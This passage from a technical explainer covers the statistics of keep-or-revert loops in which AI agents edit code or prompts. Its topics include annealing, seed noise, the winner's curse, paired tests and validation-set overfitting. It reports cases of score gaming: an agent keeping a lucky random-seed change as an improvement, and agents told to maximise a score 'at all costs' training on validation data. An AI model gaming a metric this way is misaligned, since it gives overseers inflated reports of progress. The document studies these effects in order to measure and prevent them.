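The temperature starts high and falls during the run. A common schedule multiplies it by a fixed factor $\gamma$ below 1 after each round, so that $T_k = T_0\,\gamma^{k-1}$ in round $k$. The search therefore often accepts worse changes at first but rarely does by the end. The acceptance formula comes from a 1953 physics paper by Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues. Physical scientists still use the method, and *Crystal structure prediction using graph neural combinatorial optimization* (2026) applies it to finding low-energy arrangements of atoms.

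In theory, annealing finds the best solution if the temperature falls slowly enough. The working version can get worse along the way, although the search can store the best version it has seen. In the normal model, for the agent with $m = -1$ and $s = 1$, the greedy rule gains 0.083 per trial. At a temperature of 0.5, the accepted losses cancel the gains exactly, and at a temperature of 1 the search loses 0.159 per trial. Accepting worse changes helps only if it leads to versions from which better changes are available. This cannot happen in the normal model, because the distribution of changes is the same for every incumbent.

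### Does annealing help a coding agent?

Yitao Li's *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (March 2026) tested this on four tasks, with three runs per method. Two were the tumour rules and the image-classifier settings described earlier. The third involved eight settings for fine-tuning a small language model to recognise positive and negative reviews. The fourth involved twelve settings for XGBoost, a standard prediction program, used to predict people's income bracket from census data. Only two of the tasks included a comparison with annealing.

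| Task | Greedy | Annealing | Effort, greedy | Effort, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour rules, test accuracy | 95.9% | 94.1% | 3.3 rounds | 6.7 rounds |
| Income prediction, AUC (1 is perfect) | 0.9314 | 0.9313 | about 13 evaluations | about 28 evaluations |

The greedy rule did at least as well on both tasks with half the effort. Yitao Li attributes this to language models proposing changes from a narrow range of conventional solutions. If that range contains a single peak, there is no valley to cross, so the greedy rule climbs the peak as well as any other rule and annealing only adds noise. If most harmful changes are also small compared with the temperature, annealing accepts nearly all of them and the search drifts at random.

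Some of the evidence fits this explanation. On the income task, all the agent's runs ended in the same region, for example with decision trees five to seven levels deep. Two of the three image-classifier runs finished with identical values for all sixteen settings. The evidence fits the part about drifting less well. Annealing rarely accepted a worse change on the income task, so the near-tie there was between two searches that behaved almost alike.

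The result on the tumour rules is also weaker than it looks. The test set has 114 samples, so the gap of 1.8 points is about two patients. Accuracy varied by 1.8 points (one standard deviation) between the three annealing runs, so a gap of this size is quite possible by chance. Luck in the first round may explain part of the gap. First proposals scored anywhere from 92.1% to 97.4% on the validation set, and Yitao Li found that this first score largely determined the final result. Both methods treat a first proposal that improves on the starting rules the same way, so any part of the gap due to that luck did not come from the acceptance rule.

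The most serious limitation is that the runs ended early. A greedy run stopped after two failed rounds in a row, and the first round supplied most of the improvement on every task. In the fine-tuning task, the first round added about 4 points of validation accuracy, the second added less than half a point, and then progress stopped. Annealing is meant to help after the easy gains run out, and these runs barely reached that point. On the tumour rules, the chance of accepting a change that got one fewer validation sample right started at 85% and was still about 25% in the seventh round, when the average annealing run was ending, so those runs ended before the search had become nearly greedy. By comparison, the crystal study ran its annealing for 200,000 steps.

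The greedy rule is therefore a sensible choice for a short run with a capable agent, mainly because it is simpler and nothing in these results favours the alternative. The experiment provides little evidence about loops with hundreds of trials or problems where the best solution is isolated. On problems of the latter kind, Redko and colleagues found that greedy language models did worse than a conventional optimiser.

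A different acceptance rule might not be enough in those cases either, because a rule can only accept changes that the agent proposes. On the income task, the conventional optimiser CMA-ES used an unusual combination of settings, including trees eight levels deep, to match the best greedy run. None of the agent's runs came near that combination under any acceptance rule.

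## When chance decides what is kept

The arithmetic so far assumed that the same code always gets the same score. In practice, most scores depend partly on luck, either in the random numbers used in a training run or in the particular questions chosen for a small test.

### Why the same code gets different scores

Training a neural network uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights. The program generates them from a starting number called the *random seed*. The same training method with a different seed gives a different trained model and usually a different score.

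In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas measured this effect on a language model with 163 million parameters. Each run took about 3 hours 24 minutes on eight rented GPUs and cost more than $50. With the seed unchanged, a second run on a different machine more than a month later produced the same weights, bit for bit. Thomas then changed the seed for the initial weights, the randomness during training, or both. A lower loss is better.

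| What the seed changed | Test loss in three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and training | 3.692, 3.673, 3.654 | 0.019 |
| Training only | 3.692, 3.681, 3.681 | 0.006 |
| Initial weights only | 3.681, 3.674, 3.664 | 0.009 |

These standard deviations use the usual formula for a small sample. Thomas gives 0.0155, 0.0087 and 0.0121, but leaves out the division by the number of runs in the last two. Thomas concludes that most of the noise comes from the initial weights. The corrected figures also suggest this, but three runs are too few to distinguish 0.006 from 0.009.

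Thomas had earlier tested a series of single changes, all with seed 42. Gradient clipping, which limits sudden large updates, lowered the loss by 0.014, and adding bias terms to the attention layers lowered it by 0.023. Changing only the seed from 42 to 22 lowered it by 0.018, and changing it to 67 lowered it by 0.038. A greedy loop would have kept either seed. Seed 42 also gave the worst loss of the seven distinct runs, so any change that altered the initial weights had an easy baseline to beat. The best change, a new learning-rate schedule, lowered the loss by 0.090, which is too much to attribute to the seed.

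Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't make a comparison between two programs fair. A program with extra bias terms draws its random numbers in a different order, so it starts from different weights even with the same seed.

Some set-ups are not exactly repeatable even with a fixed seed. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran about 100 sessions in which agents tried to speed up model training, and gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. In 62 sessions the agent measured the noise itself, and these sessions were concentrated at the top of the results. In 42 of those 62, the agent found that the same recipe with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPU calculations are not fully deterministic. These differences were much smaller than those between seeds, so an agent could compare two recipes more precisely by running both on one seed.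 Measuring the noise may not have caused the better results, since a stronger model is more likely both to measure the noise and to get good results.

A small test set adds noise even without any retraining. If a program can solve a share $p$ of all possible tasks, its score on $n$ random tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.5$, that is 12.5 percentage points with 16 tasks and 3.1 points with 256. The loop in *TDAD* used only ten tasks.

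A longer test reduces the noise from the choice of questions but not the noise from the training seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the noise from the questions at ±3.4 points for a benchmark of 1,000 items, and reports that retraining the same recipe with other seeds moved the score about twice as much.

### A lucky seed in autoresearch

In the early session of 83 experiments, Karpathy's agent listed a change of the random seed from 42 to 137 as the last of its kept improvements. Like the 5% warmup, seed 137 didn't help when the agent tried it again in its overnight session of 8 March. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha quotes Karpathy as saying of such results that "these things are fragile."

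The edit was allowed because the seed is in train.py, and the lower score was a real measurement. But the session was supposed to find a better way of training, and changing the seed doesn't do that. Seed 137 happened to work well with one exact version of the program. A later edit that changes how the program uses random numbers loses that advantage but still has to beat the score from the lucky seed.

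Moving the seed into a file that the agent cannot edit would prevent this change. Chance could still affect the result through other edits, because any edit that reorders the random numbers has much the same effect as changing the seed, so an agent that tries 100 harmless edits may in effect be trying 100 seeds.

### The winner's curse

The *winner's curse* is the tendency of a candidate that was selected for its high score to be worse than that score suggests. Suppose the loop measures a candidate's gain over the incumbent with a normally distributed error, whose standard deviation is the standard error $e$. Take a candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by exactly $e$. Its measured gain is $-e + eZ$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The greedy rule keeps it if that number is positive, so if $Z > 1$, which happens 15.9% of the time. Among the candidates that pass, the average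 error is

$$E[eZ \mid Z > 1] = e\,\frac{\varphi(1)}{1 - \Phi(1)} = e\,\frac{0.242}{0.159} \approx 1.53\,e.$$

On average, then, the log shows a gain of $0.53e$ for a change that made the program worse by $e$. Each single measurement was unbiased. The bias appears because the loop throws away the unlucky candidates and keeps the lucky ones. The same calculation for other true effects gives this table, in units of $e$:

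| True effect | Chance of being kept | Average measured gain if kept | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.06 |
| +1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.37 | 2.37 |

The winner's curse barely affects large real gains. It mostly affects changes that do little or do harm, which are most of what an agent proposes once the easy gains are gone.

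The normal model from the exact-score case, in which changes have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, shows what this does to a whole run. Every measured gain now has a fresh error with standard deviation $e$. With $\sigma^2 = s^2 + e^2$, the true gain per trial under the greedy rule is

$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{\sigma}\right) + \frac{s^2}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{\sigma}\right).$$

For $m = -1$ and $s = 1$, an exact score gives an average gain of 0.083 per trial. With $e = 1$, the average is −0.020, so over 100 trials the program gets about 2 points worse, while the measured gains in the log add up to 20. The loop stops making progress on average once $e$ exceeds about 0.88.

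Published studies have found similar effects of chance. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) tests ways for a detector of faked medical images to learn from its own mistakes over 20 rounds. The best single result in the study was 87.0, but two reruns of the same configuration with other seeds gave 76.5 and 74.5. The average of the three, 79.3, was no better than a control that did no learning. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a model trained on the answers that most of its own attempts agreed on improved by 4.0 points with one seed and got worse by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others, so a test with only the first seed would have looked like a success.

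### How far a loop's own score can drift

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. In its experiments, a language model rewrites its own instructions in a loop. The model is given the current instructions and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The best version is kept if it beats the current one on the validation set. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Most runs used one of two small models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

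Their selection model adds a feature that the derivation above lacks. All the candidates in one round face the same incumbent on the same questions, so they share part of their error. The measured gain of candidate $k$ is

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is its true gain, $c$ is the shared error and $\eta_k$ is its own. The shared part cannot change which candidate ranks highest. The others can, so let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true gains within a round and $e_\eta$ that of the candidates' own errors. With $\sigma_w^2 = s^2 + e_\eta^2$, the winner of $K$ candidates leads the average of its round by $\sigma_w\kappa_K$, where $\kappa_4 \approx 1.03$. Only a fraction $h = s^2/\sigma_w^2$ of that lead is real, so if the shared error averages zero, the score overstates the winner's gain by

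$$(1 - h)\,\sigma_w\,\kappa_K.$$

If $s = 7$ points, a typical value on TREC, and $e_\eta = 5.6$ points, which is plausible for 16 questions, the winner of four leads by 9.2 points, of which 3.6 are due to luck. With 256 questions, $e_\eta$ falls to 1.4 points and the part due to luck falls to 0.3. These figures describe the winner before the loop decides whether to keep it. Requiring a positive measured gain increases the bias if most proposals are harmful.

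Hu and Tang scored every candidate in some runs on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version kept so far, depending on the model and task. On average, these later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write them made little difference.

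Using inputs from an earlier pilot, the selection model predicted fairly accurately on average how much the loops overstated the gains from changes kept in the first round. With 16 questions, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the actual figure was 9.1. For single combinations of model and task, the prediction could be wrong by several points. On Banking77, it predicted 7.0 points, and the actual overstatement was 12.9.

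Hu and Tang then ran a *pre-registered* study, which means that they wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the first run. (They finished the analysis script ten minutes late, when 16 of 336 runs were done.) Each of four combinations of model and task had eight repetitions per acceptance rule and size of validation set. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so a larger validation set improved only the measurement. These are the results for the greedy rule after 20 rounds, in percentage points:

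| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Final score above held-out accuracy, 16 questions | The same, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. Using 256 questions required sixteen times as many evaluations but produced better instructions only on TREC. In the 16-question loops on Banking77, the score on those questions rose by 12.5 points, while actual performance fell slightly.

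A code base that engineers have already tuned is more like the starting point in another of these experiments, where a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, began with a competent instruction. Over eight repetitions with 16 questions, the loops' reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

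### Asking for stronger evidence

One remedy is to average $k$ independent runs of each change. This divides the standard error by $\sqrt{k}$ but takes $k$ times as much compute, so the loop tests fewer ideas.

Another is to require a minimum gain, like the threshold $\tau$ in Gallego's rule. In the normal model, the best estimate of a change's true effect lies between its measured gain and the average effect $m$. That estimate is positive only if the measured gain exceeds

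$$\tau^* = -m\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

The greedy rule, which uses a threshold of zero, is therefore right only if the average proposal does no harm. For the agent with $m = -1$ and $s = e = 1$, the right threshold is 1.

A loop can also re-measure only the candidates that appear to have won. The table compares these rules for the same agent on a budget of 100 measurements, assuming the incumbent's true level is known.

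| Rule | Keeps a change worth +1 | Keeps a change worth −1 | True gain from 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any measured gain | 84% | 16% | −2.0 |
| Require a measured gain above 1 | 50% | 2.3% | +2.5 |
| Measure every candidate four times, keep any average gain | 98% | 2.3% | +1.3 |
| Measure apparent winners again, require two gains | 71% | 2.5% | +3.0 |
| Exact score | 100% | 0% | +8.3 |

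Every rule that rejects the bad changes also has a drawback. The threshold rejects half of the changes worth +1. Measuring every candidate four times results in few mistakes but leaves room for only 25 candidates. Re-measuring the winners does best here because most candidates fail the first test and don't need a second. None of the rules comes near the result with an exact score.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which applies an autoresearch agent to aerospace control, combines several of these ideas. The system first measures how much the score varies between seeds. It then reruns the agent's best result on new seeds and credits the improvement only if it exceeds that variation by a set margin and the result meets the constraints on every seed. Finally, it undoes the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter, using a second seed if the first is inconclusive.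 Undoing Karpathy's 20 nanochat changes in the same way would show which of them do nothing.

When the score comes from separate questions, a *paired test* such as McNemar's, from 1947, uses the data better. The loop runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same questions and counts only those where one is right and the other wrong. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these disagreements on average. A fair coin would win at least seven of nine 9% of the time, so a candidate that wins seven fails the usual 5% limit, while one that wins eight passes with 2%. Even a candidate that wins every disagreement needs at least five of them to pass, which on a 16-question set is a measured gain of 31 percentage points.

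*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) turns the paired test into a bet so that it can stop early. Each candidate starts with a stake of 1, which grows by half each time the candidate wins a disagreement and halves each time it loses one. The loop keeps the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first. For a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, the bet is at best fair, so the expected stake never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance that its stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the loop checks the result.

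Eight straight wins are enough, because $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$, but after one loss the candidate needs ten wins in total. The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could still keep about five.

Shawn tried this on Qwen2.5 models, with another model editing their system prompts. He used 40 questions to decide which edits to keep and 120 new ones to check the results. In one experiment he planted a harmful instruction, so that removing it would be a huge improvement. The greedy rule kept about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% had no real benefit. PACE kept only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. But an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did just as well, because an improvement of 57 points or more is easy to detect.

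When Shawn made the planted fault milder, so that fixing it was worth about 18 points, the greedy rule gained the full 18 and PACE gained 14. The greedy runs had kept some false improvements but still ended with the better program.

PACE looks best when there is no planted fault to find. In tests without one, and with random sampling in the model's answers, the greedy rule kept 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE kept fewer than one. On fresh questions, 72% to 100% of the changes the greedy rule kept turned out to be useless or harmful. They lowered the smallest model's score by 4.9 points but did no net damage to the largest model's.

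A paired test across questions does not account for seed noise. It can show that one trained model answers better than another, but that model may just have had a better seed. If PACE were used on autoresearch, each bet would have to be a new pair of training runs. Accepting a change would then take at least eight runs of the candidate, which is at least forty minutes instead of five.

In *ScienceClaw*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) test a change on other tasks before keeping it. Their agent solves scientific problems in 23 disciplines and can make a repair to a failed workflow a permanent part of its program. The updated program must first solve the original problem again from a clean start, using the new part. It must then succeed on more of a separate set of validation tasks than the old program, within a fixed budget and without breaking any hard scientific constraint. The first test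 catches repairs that worked once by luck, and the second catches those that help nowhere else. A sound repair for a rare problem will fail the second test if no validation task contains that problem. The second test also has no margin for noise, so it counts an increase that is due to chance.

### Stricter rules over a whole run

Hu and Tang compared several rules with the greedy one, first on isolated decisions and then in complete runs. *Select-then-confirm* chooses the best candidate on one half of the validation set and keeps it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The *calibrated gate* applies a threshold like $\tau^*$, taking the average effect and its spread from an earlier pilot. The table gives gains in held-out accuracy with 16 questions. The figures for isolated decisions are averages over six or seven settings, with fresh questions each time, and those for complete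 runs are averages over the four pre-registered combinations.

| Rule | Gain from one isolated decision | Gain over a whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | 7.2 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | +0.06 | 2.0 |
| PACE | +0.02 | not tested |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | 5.6 |
| Calibrated gate | +0.28 | 5.0 |

Every stricter rule beat the greedy one on isolated decisions, mostly by keeping fewer changes, but none beat it over whole runs. McNemar's test did worst because it accepted only three changes in the 16 runs on TREC, where real improvements of 14 points were available. In earlier runs with three repetitions, a betting test similar to PACE accepted no changes on TREC with 16 questions and so gained nothing, while the greedy rule gained 15.8 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 64 questions, the betting test gained 16.0 points, close to the greedy rule's 17.8, and made only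 one change per run.

The gaps of 1.6 and 2.1 points for the other two rules could be due to chance. If the calibrated gate had an average benefit of about 3 points, the pre-registered study would probably have detected it. A small benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

A possible explanation is what Hu and Tang call *lock-in*. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's. If luck added 10 points to the incumbent's score, a new candidate without that luck must be more than 10 points better to replace it. After its first lucky choice, the greedy rule is therefore already strict, and adding a threshold mainly blocks real improvements. Consistent with this, the measured gains of changes kept against an already selected incumbent were inflated less than the selection model implies, by 5.2 points instead of 9.7 with 16 questions. But Hu and Tang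 did not isolate the cause.

Lock-in may also explain why the greedy rule did so much more damage in Shawn's experiment. Keeping 13 to 21 useless changes in one run would be very hard against a stored best score, because each lucky result raises the score that the next change must beat. It is easy if the loop scores the incumbent afresh every round, because earlier lucky scores no longer count. In a small experiment with only three repetitions, Hu and Tang drew new questions for every round. The loops kept twice as many changes and ended with a gain of 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

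All of these loops rewrote instructions, not code, and Hu and Tang say they have not examined code or agent tasks. The arithmetic of selection still applies to code, because it depends only on the noise in the score and the spread of true effects. But the sizes of the effects do not carry over, because a score from 16 questions is much noisier than bits per byte on a long text or the running time of a program on a quiet machine. *TDAD*'s ten-task score is a closer match to the 16-question score. The pattern of harmful proposals probably carries over too, since Karpathy's agent kept only 3% to 18% of its changes, but a coding agent's failures often crash or miss a gate, and these cannot be kept by chance.

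### Reporting the gain

The greedy rule may be a reasonable way to search, but its final score is a poor estimate of what the search achieved. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN for making a better estimate. After the search ends, SIREN freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two. One part determines how much weight each candidate gets, and the other scores the weighted mixture. Averaging these scores over the splits gives the estimate, and randomly reweighting the questions gives its margin of error without another search.

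The weights in their main experiments are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, with scores between 0 and 1, so a candidate that scores 70% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 60%. The result is close to an average over the shortlist, whereas someone who plans to use only the best program wants an estimate for that program alone.

As a simpler alternative, Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used. In runs with 16 validation questions, the gain that the loop reported was on average 10.8 points too high. Scoring on the 64 unused questions removed that bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, with a tenth as many evaluations as the loop had already used. But the average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so the remaining error was almost as large as the gain. Reliably measuring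 an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred unused questions.

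## What happens when the same validation data is reused

A loop normally scores every candidate on the same validation set, and the agent sees the results before it proposes the next edit. After hundreds of decisions, the code can fit the peculiarities of that set even if nobody cheats. Suppose a validation set of photographs happens to contain too many dark ones. A change that helps with dark photographs scores well, the loop keeps it, and the agent proposes more changes like it. The validation score then rises faster than accuracy on new photographs.

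Reusing validation data adds to the winner's curse. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing the luckiest of several candidates, or running many tests, would cause errors even with new data in every round. Standard statistical corrections deal with both, but they assume that nobody used the data to design the candidates. In a loop, each new candidate depends on earlier results from the same data.

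### How scores give away the answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far this can go on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants predict hidden labels, and a public leaderboard scores each submission on some of them. The paper's attack requires no knowledge of the task.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no labels, and an attacker submits 500 lists of random guesses. About half of the lists score above 50%, with an average of 50.6%. The attacker keeps these 250 lists and takes their majority vote on each label. The vote adds up their small advantages, so the combined list scores about 58%. On new labels it would score 50%, because it is still made of random guesses. The best single list out of 500 would have scored only about 52.4%, so most of the false gain comes from using the scores to build a new submission.

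The Ladder is Blum and Hardt's defence. It gives out a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. If $L_t$ is the error rate of submission $t$ and $\eta$ is the margin, the participant sees

$$R_t = \begin{cases} L_t \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } L_t < R_{t-1} - \eta, \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Most of the attacker's 500 lists would now get the same reply, so the attacker could not tell the slightly good ones from the slightly bad ones. The possible error in the leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions when ordinary scores are used, but only with a power of the logarithm of that number under the Ladder.

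Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically. The ranking hardly changed. The competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm in normal use, but it doesn't show that the competition needed it.

A keep-or-revert loop works somewhat like the Ladder, because it changes the incumbent only when a candidate beats the best score. Blum and Hardt suggest that a similar habit may explain why human researchers often overfit less than theory allows, since researchers who only check whether their latest model is well above their previous best are in effect using the Ladder. But an autoresearch agent also reads the exact score of every failed candidate, which the Ladder would hide.

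### Why few possible histories mean little overfitting

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) limit the feedback after each query to one bit, which tells the agent only whether its candidate beat the best so far. This limit makes it possible to calculate how misleading the validation score can be.

If the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, the agent's behaviour depends only on the replies it gets. Each possible list of replies, such as "yes, no, no, yes", then leads to one final incumbent program, which could be found by feeding the list to the agent without using the validation data. The final programs from all possible lists form a fixed collection. The real run must end with one of them, so that program's validation score is reliable if the validation set measures every program in the collection accurately.

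For a single program chosen without the validation data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading score. On $n$ independent examples, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For a collection of $N$ programs, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most $N$ times as large. Setting this total to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

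$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

It remains to count the programs. Bertran and colleagues allow 50 queries and at most seven improvements. The first query always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. Reaching the seventh therefore means that six more improvements occurred somewhere among the other 49 queries, which is possible in

$$N = \binom{49}{6} \approx 14 \text{ million}$$

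ways. To cover all seven improvements at once with 95% confidence, the 5% chance of failure is divided by seven, so $\delta = 0.05/7$. With 5,000 validation examples, the first incumbent has $N = 1$ and an error of at most 2.4 percentage points. The seventh has an error of at most 4.7 points. Fourteen million possible programs only double the error because $N$ appears inside a logarithm.

The number of examples matters much more. These are the bounds from the same formula for validation sets of other sizes:

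| Validation examples | Bound at the first improvement | Bound at the seventh |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42 points | 83 points |
| 256 | 10.5 points | 20.8 points |
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 50,000 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

The limit on improvements is also essential. Suppose an agent starts with random guesses for 4,000 binary labels, flips one guess per query, and keeps each flip that raises the score. Even with one-bit replies, it would get every label right after about 4,000 queries without learning anything about the task. About 2,000 of those queries would be improvements, and for that many the bound is 59 points, which is too loose to be useful. The Ladder blocks this strategy because each flip gains only 0.025 points, which is less than its margin. Karpathy's two-day session had 700 queries and 20 improvements, and a run with those totals would have a bound of 9.6 points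 on 5,000 examples.

Most loops show the agent the full score, which this bound does not cover. The same counting argument still works, but accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so 50 full scores allow vastly more histories than 50 yes-or-no replies, and the bound weakens to about 21 points. This is a worst-case limit, and a typical agent may overfit by much less.

### Do agents overfit in practice?

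Bertran and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, images and ordinary text. Seven of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the eighth had 5 million tokens of text. The agent, a Claude Opus model, worked much as the agent in autoresearch does.

With full scores, validation and held-out results stayed close on all eight datasets. With one-bit feedback, the agent did as well on held-out data as it did with full scores, or slightly better, in three runs per dataset. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points. A tighter version of the bound, which works for accuracy, allowed errors of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Hiding the score therefore seems to be a precaution that does little harm to performance, at least in short runs where each improvement is fairly large. An agent fine-tuning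 a setting over hundreds of trials may benefit more from the exact numbers.

Bertran and colleagues also tested whether the agent's improvements could be described very briefly. Another agent summarised each improved version in a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result from this prompt and the training data, without access to the first agent's code or the validation set. Such a short prompt cannot hold the details of thousands of validation examples, so any gain the fresh agent reproduces should come from the method itself. For the film reviews, even a 64-token prompt contained little more than the name of a pretrained model, a learning rate and a batch size.

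The fresh agent reproduced the results of 38 of 41 improved versions, where a result counted as reproduced if it was no more than 5% worse in relative terms. That standard was loose enough that a small amount of overfitting could go unnoticed, since it allows an accuracy of 94% to drop by 4.7 points. But the prompts did contain useful information, because agents given an empty prompt did only about as well as the first agent had on its first attempt. In a separate test on language modelling, a recipe with about thirty non-standard choices still worked when cut to 16 tokens but failed at 8.

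The formal guarantee for this method is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, counting the possible 32-token prompts bounds overfitting at about 20 points on 5,000 examples, so the experiment is better evidence.

The results were very different when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, mostly because the agents had trained on the validation examples. None of these 38 results survived compression into a 128-token prompt. Several tasks in this test also had deliberately wrong labels or much smaller validation sets, including an image task whose set was cut from 5,000 examples to 200. The test shows that the compression method can detect severe overfitting, but not which of these changes caused it.

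### Falling results in long searches

Earlier studies of research agents found that results on hidden test data got worse when searches ran long, and attributed this to overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 30 past Kaggle competitions. Its system keeps a population of programs instead of a single incumbent, but relies on validation scores in the same way.

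In one version, each agent chose its own way of splitting the data and reported its own score. In the other, called *hidden consistent evaluation*, the researchers split the labelled data once. The agents trained on 80% of it, the search used another 10% to score candidates, and the last 10% served only to choose the final program. Separate code computed all the scores, and the agents never saw the labels for either 10% portion. The table gives the average percentile among human competitors on the hidden test data (higher is better).

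| Evaluation | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden and consistent | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With self-reported scores, the results peaked early and then declined. The drop between 24 and 72 hours is too small to mean much by itself, since each average has a standard error of about 4 points. But the other version kept improving over the same period and ended almost 20 points ahead.

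Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the search had overfitted the 10% that it used for scoring. They compared choosing the final program by its score on that part with choosing it by its score on the unused 10%. Test results kept improving as the search went on with either method, and the difference between them was small. If the search had overfitted, the first method should have given worse test results over time, and the second should have worked better. The researchers conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation, caused the earlier decline, although they warn that real overfitting may appear when agents have more compute.

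"Noise" here covers more than random variation. When each program uses its own split, one can win because its split happened to be easy. Bugs can also produce false scores. In one competition, an agent's code stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function up for the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so the function returned an error of exactly zero for any predictions. In a greedy keep-or-revert loop, a bug like this would end all progress, because no later candidate can beat a perfect score.

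The comparison changed the split, the visibility of the labels and the scoring code at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) provides some evidence that consistent evaluation matters. It compares the program an agent selected by its own validation score with the program that was best on the test data. The selected program was 1.9 percentile points behind when one long session reused the same validation code throughout, and 6.8 points behind when independent attempts each designed their own validation. The paper offers consistency only as a likely reason for the difference. Independent attempts may also differ more in quality, so that choosing the wrong one loses more points.

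### How large the effect is over hundreds of rounds

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of reuse in much longer runs. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest land, for 200 rounds, all scored on the same validation set. In one version, the loop kept the best candidate whenever it showed any gain. With 2,000 validation examples, the program's true accuracy rose by 7.04 points over the run, and the validation score overstated this gain by 0.43 points. With 10,000 examples, the overstatement was 0.15 points. These overstatements include the ordinary luck in picking the top scorer, so the part due to reuse is probably smaller still.

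However, many individual decisions were wrong. Over 30 runs with 2,000 validation examples, the loop kept about 390 changes, of which 75 had no effect or did harm on held-out data. Increasing the set to 10,000 examples hardly helped, as 71 of about 426 kept changes still had no effect or did harm. This is partly because a larger set also lets smaller effects decide what the loop keeps.

REUSE, the acceptance rule that Sun and colleagues propose, is designed to prevent these mistakes. It tells the agent only which candidate it kept, if any, and demands stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. If the loop has kept $p$ changes before round $t$ and tests $K$ candidates per round, there are

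$$\binom{t-1}{p} K^p$$

possible histories, since each kept change could have come in any earlier round and could have been any of the $K$ candidates. The rule divides its total allowance for error among them and reserves most of it for the early rounds, when large gains are common.

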